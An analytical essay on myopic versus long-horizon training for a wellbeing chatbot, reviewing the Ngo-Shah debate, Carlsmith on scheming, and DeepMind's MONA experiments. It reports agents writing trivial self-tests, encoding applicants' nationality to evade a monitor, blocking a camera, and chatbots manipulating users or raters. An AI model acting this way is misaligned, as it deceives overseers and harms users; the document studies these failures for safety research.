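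The third premise is harder to apply, because harm may come from many replies that are each acceptable. Suppose every reassuring reply lowers the woman's functioning at week 26 by 0.02 points on a ten-point scale. A hundred such replies would lower it by two points. No rater could detect the effect of one reply, and she might be right to approve of any single reply, since comfort on a bad evening could easily be worth 0.02 points.

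Under myopic training, a rater can still look back as far as she likes and see the pattern, because the horizon only limits how far forward rewards count. A clinician who sees the previous 99 replies can reject the hundredth. But that would take a lot of reading, and in this example the hundredth reply does no more harm than the first. She would do better to judge the chatbot's habit by asking whether she would want it to answer this way every time the woman brought up her job. A developer could put that question to raters and still train on single replies.

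The fourth premise depends on who gives the approval. Christiano suggests giving Hugh a few hours to settle on a rating. A user presses thumbs-up within seconds, so it is much more plausible that a clinician reading transcripts would notice harmful replies than that the user would. Evidence that thumbs-ups lead to manipulation therefore counts more against relying on approval from the user being influenced than against relying on approval from an independent overseer.

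Even a careful overseer can lead an agent to take bad risks by rating its actions on the wrong scale. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. The comparisons used in RLHF have a similar weakness, because they record which reply is better but not by how much. A reply that is slightly better for 99 users and disastrous for one can win 99 comparisons out of 100.

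Gradual shaping doesn't require a plan, because a series of approved replies can all push a user in the same direction. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, but it also doesn't reward a reply for the push. Suppose reply A gets an approval rating of 0.90 and reply B gets 0.88, but B also makes the user more generous, raising each of her next 100 ratings by 0.01. Myopic training favours A, but training that adds up all the ratings favours B, because the later increases add a full point to B's total.

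Myopic training therefore protects the user from shaping that lowers her immediate approval, but not from shaping that she approves of at the time. Some of the ratings the developer collects for the next version will come from users the current version has already changed, so the drift can continue across versions.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's answers

Ngo's first objection is that approval training makes the overseer's job much harder, because she has to predict the long-run value of each action. For AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, the developers only needed a rule for who had won. Ngo estimates that the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing how the audience reacts. He thinks an overseer who judges actions in advance may have to be considerably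 more intelligent than the system she is training.

Shah answers that someone has to make the prediction, since nobody can wait a hundred years to rate an action. He would rather have the overseer make it, possibly with the system's help, because no one can yet trust the system to choose what people would consider good. He also points to methods meant to make the overseer more capable than the system in training. In iterated amplification, the overseer breaks a hard question into easier ones and gets AI help with each. In debate, the overseer judges arguments between AI systems.

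Both positions are weaker for a wellbeing chatbot. A developer can wait 26 weeks for the results, which removes part of Shah's reason for relying on predictions. Ngo's comparison only works if people can recognize a good outcome when they see one, but a high survey score, unlike a win at Go, is ambiguous.

Ngo added that he would consider myopic training more competitive if credit assignment over long periods turned out to be a major bottleneck. It was still one six years later, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes the difficulty of telling which actions in a long interaction contributed to the result. One way around this is to reward partial progress. *Tev* (2026) presents 1,170 training environments for AI agents in which software can verify such progress, and rewarding it at every step made some otherwise intractable tasks trainable.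 This research is meant to improve agents that work for hours or days. Ngo's concession applies more strongly to a wellbeing reward that takes months, because a developer can't verify partial progress so easily when a woman is deciding whether to leave her job.

His second objection is that useful approval would reward the same behaviour as a long-horizon reward. Suppose an overseer approves of actions to the extent that she expects them to lead to more berries. If more power would help the system collect berries, she will approve of steps that give it power. Shah replies that she will disapprove when she sees the system trying to take over the world to get berries, and the system will stop.

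Ngo supports this objection with a mathematical equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the next situation. The same actions are best if a long-horizon learner with discount factor γ receives the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next situation. To see why, move the last term to the other side:

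M(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max M(s′, a′)

This is the standard equation for the long-run value of an action, with M in place of the value, so any approval function is the long-run value of actions under some reward. Conversely, if an overseer's approval matches the long-run value of each action under a faulty reward, myopic training has the same best policy as long-horizon training on that reward.

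Shah accepts the equivalence but sees no reason to make the conversion. Approval already measures how good each action is, and the learner would have to work that out again from the converted reward.

The formula also differs from the rewards a developer would normally use because it subtracts the highest approval available in the next situation. If a reply makes the woman a more generous rater, the subtracted amount grows and exactly cancels what the chatbot would gain from her later generosity. A developer who adds up six months of thumbs-ups leaves this subtraction out. So the long-horizon rewards that are easiest to write down are still unsafe, even though a safe one can exist for every safe approval function.

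Ngo's third objection is that an overseer can use reward to penalize anything she can penalize through approval, if she notices it equally well in both cases. Shah agrees that a person giving rewards could have stopped the boat from circling, but he thinks people are better at giving approval, because judging an action comes more naturally than assigning rewards so that the right behavior earns the highest total. Ngo accepts this for tasks in which people already know what the system should do. He thinks rewarding outcomes is easier for systems that invent new strategies, because nobody knows in advance how good each step is.

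By the end of the exchange, Shah and Ngo broadly agreed on where they differed. Shah thinks people can often judge an action without estimating its consequences, while Ngo thinks useful approval will mostly consist of such estimates. Shah points out that most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubts they reach that judgment by predicting outcomes. He concedes that an overseer training a system more intelligent than herself would probably have to focus on consequences, but he thinks methods such as amplification could keep her more intelligent than the system. Ngo was also considering overseers more intelligent than the system, and thought the answer would depend on how amplification works in practice.

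Both kinds of judgement are useful for a chatbot. A clinician doesn't need a six-month forecast to reject a reply that lies to the user, discourages her from seeing friends or makes her feel guilty for ending the conversation. Shah's account seems right in such cases. But if the choice is between comforting the woman and asking why she still hasn't spoken to her manager, both replies are acceptable, and the clinician has to guess which one will help. Approval of single replies is therefore better for setting limits on influence than for finding out what benefits people.

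### Manipulating the overseer

Ngo agrees that the two kinds of training can differ sharply if a system can tamper with its own feedback. Long-horizon training rewards a system for reaching situations where its feedback is inflated, whereas a myopic learner may exploit such situations when they arise but isn't systematically rewarded for seeking them out. He doubts this matters much in practice, because a system is unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its own training code.

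Ngo acknowledges that this doubt doesn't apply to people's judgements. A chatbot affects its user's judgement in every conversation, and because its replies vary, some will happen to make her rate it more generously. Training can reinforce those replies even if the chatbot never tried to manipulate her. The case for a one-step horizon is therefore stronger for a chatbot rated by its own users than for the systems Ngo mainly had in mind. He explicitly set aside systems trained only to produce language.

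Ngo still thinks a capable myopic system could manipulate its overseer. In his example, a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the complete book would contain propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If her prediction is detailed enough, she imagines the propaganda, becomes more sympathetic to it and gives the paragraph a higher rating. If she can't predict in that much detail, he argues, she also can't judge useful but complicated plans.

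*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI systems, describes an overseer who approves or disapproves of a system's actions. If she sees less of the system's output, she is harder to persuade but worse at predicting what the output will lead to. If she disapproves whenever she is unsure, the system can only take actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain. The essay considers separating the approval from the action, so that she could judge an action without being affected by it. It concludes that perfect separation is impossible, because any information about the action changes her state of mind.

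A chatbot's developer can partly separate the evaluation from the chatbot's influence by asking someone outside the conversation. A clinician who reads a summary hasn't spent six months confiding in the chatbot, so its influence on the woman doesn't directly affect the clinician's judgement. But the summary may leave out the tone or repetition that makes the influence work. The novel example also seems less worrying for ordinary conversations than for a capable author with a plan, because a clinician can reject a habit of discouraging outside friendships without predicting every later message.

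### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Ngo and Shah both doubt that myopic training would make a model stop thinking about the future. Evan Hubinger, who studies how trained models might acquire unwanted goals, cares more about how the model thinks than about the training horizon. He sees myopic thinking as a way to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal that it can pursue later. *Open Problems with Myopia* also uses "myopia" to describe the model's thinking, and says that myopic training might produce it but doesn't guarantee it.

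The essay illustrates the distinction with a button. Pressing it gives a model 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A model that optimizes only for the current episode should press it every time. A model that refrains is giving up reward now to have more later, as a deceptive model does when it hides its real goal during training.

Even a model that cares only about the current episode may refrain from pressing the button. If every episode's model presses it, each one after the first ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points, while if none presses it, each gets 0. A model that expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does might conclude that it will score 9 points more by refraining. This possibility is theoretical, and few chatbots are likely to face such a neat choice, but it shows that a one-episode goal doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

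*Non-myopia stories* describes a more ordinary route from short-sighted training to long-term planning. An AI system adds one feature to a piece of software in each episode, and a programmer scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The system learns to predict how many users the company would have if it released a given feature, and uses those predictions to choose features. Training reinforces this behaviour because the predictions match the programmer's guesses. The system ends up working towards long-term growth even though every reward arrives within the episode.

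A chatbot could learn to plan in the same way if a clinician rated its replies by their expected benefit after six months. It would score well if it could predict how a reply would affect the user later and whether the clinician would foresee that effect. The developer may want this, because a chatbot that can't think ahead will give poor career advice. Safety depends on whether the chatbot thinks ahead only to give a good answer now, or also acts to bring about a future it prefers.

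Hubinger also disputes Ngo's view that a capable myopic system needs an overseer who predicts the consequences of its actions. A developer could train a system to imitate an overseer and reward it only for how closely its output matches hers, so a manipulative output would earn nothing for its effect on anyone. For a chatbot, this might mean training it to copy good therapists' replies instead of rewarding it for replies that users or raters like. Such training could pass on the therapists' forethought without rewarding influence over the user, but it would also pass on their mistakes. Ngo accepts that his manipulation argument may not apply to this method, but he doubts that imitation could compete with other ways of training capable systems.

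### Long episodes and long-term goals

Training over months might also give a chatbot long-term goals that it would keep pursuing after the half-year ended. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this possibility in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He calls this scheming, and says it depends on beyond-episode goals, which are goals about what happens after an episode ends.

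Carlsmith mainly uses "episode" to mean the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a developer labels each reply with the user's survey answer at week 26, this episode lasts for months, even though training optimizes one reply at a time.

Carlsmith imagines training a model on month-long episodes. Such training penalizes the model for ignoring what happens three weeks later, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about the distant future. If the model gave up reward this month for something it wanted next year, training would weaken that tendency. The exception is a model that earns high reward because it wants to protect its later goal. The same reasoning applies whether episodes last five minutes or a year, so longer episodes don't directly reward goals that extend beyond them.

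Carlsmith still expects longer episodes to make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on months-long episodes gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences and learns to predict them better. If it acquired a goal beyond the episode, it would already have many of the habits needed to pursue it. Carlsmith also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He says he doesn't know how to justify it.

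*Non-myopia stories* suggests that long-term goals might arise because a goal is simpler if it doesn't have to specify an end date. But that would favour unlimited goals over goals with any fixed time limit, whether five minutes or six months. Carlsmith says it isn't clear that five minutes is meaningfully simpler than a month, so simplicity gives little reason to expect a difference between short and long episodes.

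A long episode can also be risky even if the model's goals don't extend beyond it. A model that pursues only reward within a month has a month to interfere with how it receives that reward, and a chatbot trained on the week-26 survey would have half a year.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that systems trained to maximize future reward may try to preserve themselves, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. This supports premise 2 but doesn't show how the risk depends on episode length.

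Other researchers have measured how language models weigh present against future benefits. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied a small version of the openly available model Qwen3. They report that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people do, though this preference varies with context. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) tested whether instructions could make models value later rewards more. Most models still discounted the future heavily when told to take a long-term view, but two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, shifted towards later rewards.

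These results make it doubtful that a developer can tell from a model's training horizon alone how far ahead the model looks. No developer is known to train language models on outcomes months away, yet some models already favour later benefits. But choosing a larger sum next year over a smaller one today is different from having a goal and acting to protect it. Neither study compared models trained on short episodes with models trained on long ones, so the studies can't show whether long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely.

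Another concern is models that pursue reward itself. OpenAI's alignment blog uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms a picture of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. Such a model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect another aim. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026) that it is "worryingly likely" that others could influence such models from a distance, for example by promising to reward them later. If so, a model trained only on immediate rewards might still respond to later ones once it was in use. This is a prediction about possible models, and the argument doesn't depend on long training episodes.

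Developers may not need long training episodes to get useful long-term advice. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within about a year but doesn't know how. An AI system that pursues only immediate reward could still help if the person can recognize a good next step when it suggests one. Similarly, a clinician might recognize that a chatbot's question is helpful even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself. Her ratings could then steer the chatbot's advice towards the user's future, even if the chatbot aimed only for a high rating.

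This approach is weakest when the clinician can't tell good advice from advice that merely sounds good, because training will then reward both. Carlsmith adds that rewarding short episodes for their predicted long-term results may itself give a model long-term goals, and that the length of the episode doesn't limit how far ahead those goals extend. He also expects forecasts to be noisier than observed outcomes, which makes it harder to distinguish the goal a developer wants from similar ones. For example, a clinician may predict that a user will be content in six months but be unable to tell whether the chatbot will have improved the user's life or made the user depend on it.

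## Short-sighted training guided by far-sighted approval

In a January 2025 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method based on the idea of rewarding single actions for their forecast effects. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In MONA, an overseer forecasts how useful an action will be. Training reinforces the action based on that forecast and any immediate reward, but not on anything that happens later. Rohin Shah, who had defended myopic training against Ngo, was the paper's senior author.

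MONA is a response to reward hacking, earning high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step ones. Flattering a user to get a thumbs-up is a single-step hack, because the chatbot needs only one reply. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the reward together and would not have earned it separately. Ten conversations that lower a woman's expectations of work enough to raise her survey answer are a multi-step hack if no single conversation would have done so. MONA's developers designed it to prevent multi-step hacks, even ones the overseer would not recognize.

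### From the ordinary objective to MONA

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action with the highest expected discounted return, which includes its own later rewards. A greedy, or myopic, agent maximizes only r(s, a), the immediate reward for action a in situation s. MONA keeps this one-step horizon but adds a second kind of reward:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the episode.

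Suppose the woman rates a reassuring reply 0.9, a question about her manager 0.6, and a remark that most people dislike their jobs 0.7. A greedy chatbot trained on her ratings reassures her. A clinician, using the same scale, forecasts long-term benefits of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Adding these to her ratings gives 1.1, 1.3 and 0.8, so a chatbot trained with MONA asks about her manager. The remark about other people's jobs might lead to the highest survey answer at week 26, but it still scores lowest because the clinician either didn't foresee that effect or didn't count it as a benefit.

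Approval can come from human ratings, a reward model fitted to them, a hand-written rule, or an AI judge that applies written principles. An overseer can spend weeks on a judgement if training happens offline, but the approval must not depend on the action's observed effects.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do better than imitation. If the approval equals the reward an expert could go on to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals what the best possible policy could go on to earn, MONA finds the best policy. But "best" is defined by the developer's original reward, so approval based on perfect forecasts of the week-26 survey would bring back the incentive to lower the user's expectations.

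### Which states each agent has an incentive to control

The paper's main theorem is about control incentives, which exist when changing something is a means to more reward. In its diagram, action aᵢ leads to situation sᵢ, which determines the rewards for that step and leads on to sᵢ₊₁, and so on until the last step, T. Theorem 3.1 compares the two agents as they take action aᵢ:

- An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every situation and reward from step i to step T.
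- A MONA agent has a control incentive on sᵢ and on the immediate reward and approval at step i, but on no later situation or reward.

The proof traces the paths of arrows that start at aᵢ. For the ordinary agent, a path runs from aᵢ through every later situation to a reward the agent is maximizing. The MONA agent doesn't maximize later rewards, so no path through sᵢ₊₁ reaches anything it is maximizing.

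A chatbot trained on six months of ratings therefore has an incentive to control the woman's mood next Sunday and her standards three months from now. With MONA, it has an incentive to control only the situation right after its reply and the scores the reply receives. It can still raise those scores by impressing the clinician with a reply that merely sounds therapeutic.

The theorem requires that the approval at step i not depend on later situations, so the diagram has no arrow from them to the approval. If the developer makes the approval depend on later situations, the incentive to control them returns. Even without that dependence, an action that prepares a hack may happen to look good at the time. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but can't guarantee that an agent won't carry one out.

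### Trivial tests, hidden nationality and a blocked camera

The researchers built three environments in which ordinary reinforcement learning could lead to hacking. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length. The setup represents situations in which people rely on an AI system to help define success.

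Ordinary reinforcement learning carried reward from the program back to the tests. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. It earned high reward but did badly on held-out tests. MONA used the same scores without carrying reward from the program back to the tests. The model then earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the held-out tests.

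In a 2025 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA didn't also lead to trivial tests, which are correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that MONA creates no pressure towards them, and that the scoring model probably gave some credit for thoroughness despite its instructions. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA may therefore work best when the overseer finds preparation for a hack at least slightly worse than honest work. If a clinician were indifferent to remarks that lower a user's expectations, MONA would neither encourage nor discourage them.

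The loan environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on it. The monitor, a separate model, penalized hints of nationality in the rewritten text. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than this and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance dropped sharply. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh applicant's. The agent trained with MONA averaged roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

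In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned reward. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which made it easier to learn to convey it indirectly. Similarly, if a chatbot developer penalizes openly manipulative language, a model that already avoids such language may learn to influence users through tone.

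The third environment, a four-by-four grid called Camera Dropbox, allowed longer sequences. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. They calculated approval as the future reward of a policy that behaved as intended, plus random noise to imitate a poor forecaster.

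With accurate forecasts, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, and agents with longer horizons became more likely to block the camera. With noisier forecasts, agents with very short horizons often failed to solve the task. As the horizon grew longer, agents first showed the intended behaviour and then the hack. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the safe horizon was longer.

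MONA can remove a hack as well as prevent one. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always hacked, and training with MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour.

The researchers could see which horizon was best by counting boxes. A developer who lengthened a chatbot's horizon would see survey scores rise, but couldn't tell from the scores when the chatbot had stopped helping users and started lowering their standards. If the forecasts are noisy, improving them would be safer than extending the horizon.

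### When outcomes determine the approval

Human forecasts are expensive, and a developer could avoid them by letting the episode continue and scoring how it ends. Farquhar and colleagues tried a cautious version of this in the loan experiment, using a separate model that training never changed to make the decisions. This kept the rewriting model from coordinating with its own later decisions, but the hack still reappeared. In a comparison run, a language model judged the rewritten text without seeing any decision, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the outcome.

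This can happen without planning. Some rewritten applications will happen to describe Welsh applicants slightly more warmly. The frozen model accepts warmly described applicants more often, and accepting a Welsh applicant is always correct in this data set. Warm descriptions of Welsh applicants therefore earn more approval, and training makes them more common. The diagram now has a path from the rewritten text through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so Theorem 3.1 no longer applies. Labelling replies with the week-26 survey adds the same kind of path through the user.

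The person being influenced doesn't have to cooperate. In a further analysis, Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen decision-maker the applications rewritten by the ordinary reinforcement learning agent throughout its training. Early on, the hack worked about as well on the frozen model as on the agent itself. The agent only later developed a version that it could read better than the frozen model could. A chatbot could similarly start by relying on common reactions, such as feeling relieved when someone says their problem is normal.

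The analogy with a wellbeing survey is weak in several ways. The frozen model was the same for every application and answered immediately, so training could quickly find what changed its answers. The noise and delay in survey answers make a precise hidden code unlikely, but they protect less against a general change of tone, which is what the loan model learned.

The researchers also made the reward for the hack unusually large. Using nationality could raise the average score from 0.4 to 1, and no one knows whether lowering a user's standards would raise survey answers nearly as much. If improving users' lives raised those answers more than lowering their standards did, training on outcomes would mostly favour improving their lives.

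The most important difference is that nationality had no legitimate use in the loan decision. The researchers could rule it out and lose only accuracy they didn't want. A chatbot can't help a user without influencing her, so discarding outcome labels would also discard evidence about which advice works. The experiment can't show how much of the influence rewarded by such labels would be harmful.

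A developer could adapt the nationality test to look for one harmful behavior, exploiting suggestible users, by comparing pairs of conversation histories that are identical except for a cue that one user readily adopts other people's opinions. If the chatbot encouraged that user to expect less of work but challenged the other, it would probably have learned to exploit suggestibility. The test would miss a chatbot that lowered everyone's standards equally.

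### A chatbot scored by clinicians' forecasts

To build a MONA version of the Sunday chatbot, a developer first has to decide what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A clinician could score single replies or whole conversations of about twenty replies. Scoring whole conversations lets the clinician see whether a hard question led to anything useful, but it also lets the chatbot learn tactics that work across several replies, such as making the woman anxious and then soothing her. Single replies seem the safer starting point, provided the clinician sees enough of the earlier conversations to notice repetition.

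The chatbot would write several possible replies at the same point in a conversation. The clinician would judge how much each was likely to help the woman over six months, by the goals she had stated at the start, and would explain why. If the clinician were instead asked to predict how satisfied the woman would say she was at week 26, an accurate answer would have to give credit to replies that lowered her standards. The developer would fit a reward model to the clinician's judgements and train the chatbot with a discount factor of zero. Surveys could later test whether the finished chatbot helped people, but they would not change the scores of individual replies.

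The chatbot could also explain to the clinician why it chose each reply, which might help her see the value of an unusual question. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations can make single-step hacking more likely, because a persuasive justification can raise the score of a poor reply.

The design is close to what companies already do. Lindner told Filan that RLHF is in a sense already MONA, because developers typically optimize single responses for people's approval. Ash, the mental health chatbot trained partly on clinicians' comparisons, is even closer to the design. Most chatbot developers are therefore deciding whether to keep training on approval and improve the forecasts behind it, or to start training on outcome labels.

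Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to the wellbeing chatbot, they might look like this:

| Source of approval | Chatbot version | Influence that could earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | Clinician asks whether the reply would help if she took over | Influence she would use herself |
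| Overseer predicts the action's value if the agent continues | Clinician forecasts the reply's benefit as the chatbot carries on | Influence she expects to help |
| A more powerful predictor makes the forecast | Panel or prediction market forecasts the survey | Any influence the forecasters foresee |
| Simulation that the overseer completes | Clinician continues with a simulated user | Nudges that she or the simulated user follows unknowingly |
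| Simulation that the agent completes | Chatbot continues with a simulated user | Any influence the simulator rewards |
| Real outcome | Week-26 survey labels the reply | Any influence that raises the survey answer |

The paper's main language-model experiments used the second kind of approval, which the researchers expect will often be the right choice. It requires the clinician to see why a reply would help, but she doesn't need to be able to come up with the reply herself.

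A panel would make the forecasts less noisy. Averaging nine clinicians' scores cuts the random error to a third if their errors are independent. It doesn't remove errors they share, such as a common professional belief that confronting people is good for them. Paying panel members for accuracy would reward them for predicting the survey answer, whatever caused it, because that answer is the only result available to check their forecasts against. Farquhar and colleagues describe the equivalent for loans, in which traders in a prediction market notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer then approves the text without knowing why the traders bet on it.

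Alternatively, a model could use psychological theory to score replies for features such as perspective-taking, as Anderson and colleagues propose. Such a model doesn't use the later survey, so it wouldn't score a reply higher for lowering the user's standards unless the theory favoured that. But the chatbot could learn phrases that sound like perspective-taking and repeat them whether or not they help. The theory could also be wrong about what helps a particular person.

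### Forecasters fitted to past users

Instead of asking clinicians, a developer could fit a model to past users' surveys and use it to predict how a new reply will affect the answer at week 26. It is unclear whether these predictions count as approval or as outcome feedback. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval should not depend on directly observing the results of the agent's action. The prediction uses no observation of what this reply did to this woman, so it literally meets this condition. The model is fitted to earlier users' outcomes, but clinicians also learn their job partly by seeing how earlier patients fared.

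The clinician, however, can ask how a reply would benefit the user and reject it if she dislikes the answer. The forecaster gives a high rating to any kind of reply that tended to precede high survey scores, even if those scores were high because users had lowered their standards and not because their lives had improved.

Filan argued that this kind of partial knowledge is dangerous because an overseer who foresees a hack's good result, but not the bad route to it, will approve the hack. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to reward the hack, and one who also understands the route can refuse. Lindner agreed, but thought this unlikely when people imagine the consequences themselves, though he accepted that it could happen with a prediction market. A forecaster fitted to survey answers has the same problem, because it learns to predict results without learning which routes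 to them are acceptable.

The source of the forecaster's data also affects how much influence it rewards. If the developer fits the forecaster once to sessions with human therapists, it can learn to reward the kinds of influence those therapists used. The chatbot might also exploit the forecaster's errors on unfamiliar replies. If the data come from an earlier chatbot, the forecaster can also learn to reward the ways that chatbot influenced its users. If the developer refits the forecaster to data from each new version's users, this recreates the policy iteration loop, which comes close to training on the outcome itself.

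A forecaster fitted to survey answers is therefore better seen as indirect outcome feedback, even if the developer fits it only once. It would be safer to show clinicians its predictions as evidence about broad types of reply. If it predicted a surprising benefit, they could look for an explanation and approve such replies only if they found one they accepted. This would fail if busy clinicians just copied the predictions.

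### Follow-up work and remaining limits

Lindner told Filan that his team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in more realistic settings but hadn't managed to. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the ways to address deception by AI agents but does not test it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, tested what happens when a learned model provides the approval. In the original published data, the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with MONA and perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared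 with 99.9% under perfect approval.

These results don't show that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. His classifiers also needed examples of hacking, which he could supply because blocking a camera is easy to recognize. A developer training similar classifiers for a chatbot would need conversations in which someone had already labeled help and manipulation.

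A one-step horizon doesn't stop single-step hacks, even with perfect forecasts of later effects. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. They argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and recommend combining MONA with tools that help overseers evaluate actions. For a wellbeing chatbot, the simplest precaution would be to leave the user's rating out of the reward. The chatbot would then have no training incentive to flatter the user, but it could still learn to write whatever impresses the clinician.

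Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring rather than MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. They make an exception when a safety property is so important that even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. A delayed wellbeing reward may fit this exception, because a user whose standards have fallen gives good survey answers and has no reason to complain. The damage is much smaller than the catastrophes the researchers want to prevent, but monitoring would be less likely to reveal it.

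One drawback of MONA is that it doesn't teach an agent good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. The researchers' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Filan thought the example overstated the drawback, since strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. Overseers can often recognize a good action they wouldn't have thought of, although some opening moves by AlphaGo's successors made sense only after several more moves.

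Asking an unusual question in a conversation might seem pointless to every clinician and still help people months later. A chatbot trained only on clinicians' forecasts would be unlikely to learn to ask it. Researchers could test the question in a randomized trial, measure functioning as well as reported satisfaction, and, if it helped, try to find out why. If clinicians accepted the explanation, they could give the question higher scores. Chatbots would learn from outcomes more slowly this way than from survey labels, but clinicians could reject a technique that worked by lowering people's standards.

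## Feedback given after the outcome is known or simulated

Under MONA, a clinician rates a reply by forecasting how it will affect the user, and the reply itself can distort her forecast. Ratings from users have the same weakness. If a chatbot assures the woman who is unhappy at work that she'll find a better job within a month, she may rate the conversation highly because she believes the chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. They propose hindsight feedback, in which people rate advice after seeing how it turned out, or how a simulation predicts it would turn out. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), uses simulated outcomes.

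### Forecasts that the chatbot can distort

Liang and colleagues separate the conversation from the period in which the user acts on it. They define her utility over that later period as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is what she does and θ stands for her preferences. The sum starts when the conversation ends and covers the next N steps. The conversation leaves her in a state of mind z, which includes her beliefs and can include her mood. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the utility she can expect if the world is really in situation s and she acts from state of mind z.

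The foresight value averages this over the situations she thinks she may be in:

foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

The hindsight value averages it over the situations that a world model considers likely:

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is her belief about the state of the world s, given her state of mind z. A world model predicts what is true and what will happen, and P(s | w) is the probability it assigns to s given its information w.

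Her state of mind appears inside EU in both formulas, because the conversation should influence what she does. But the foresight value also uses her state of mind to estimate what the world is like, so a chatbot can raise it by persuading her that a television has a feature it lacks. That doesn't raise the hindsight value, as long as w doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. If the world model is a language model, the developer can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The world model may still be wrong about the television, but the chatbot can't make the error larger.

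Liang and colleagues also show how much a limited view of the future can miss. For an evaluator who sees N steps ahead, everything later can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. As a share of the largest possible difference over an endless future, this is γᴺ⁺¹. If a step is a week, a 26-week view misses up to 6% with a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 76% with 0.99. Half a year of hindsight could therefore miss most of what matters to someone who cares about the distant future. The result also assumes that her preferences θ stay the same.

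### Advice about televisions, restaurants and courses

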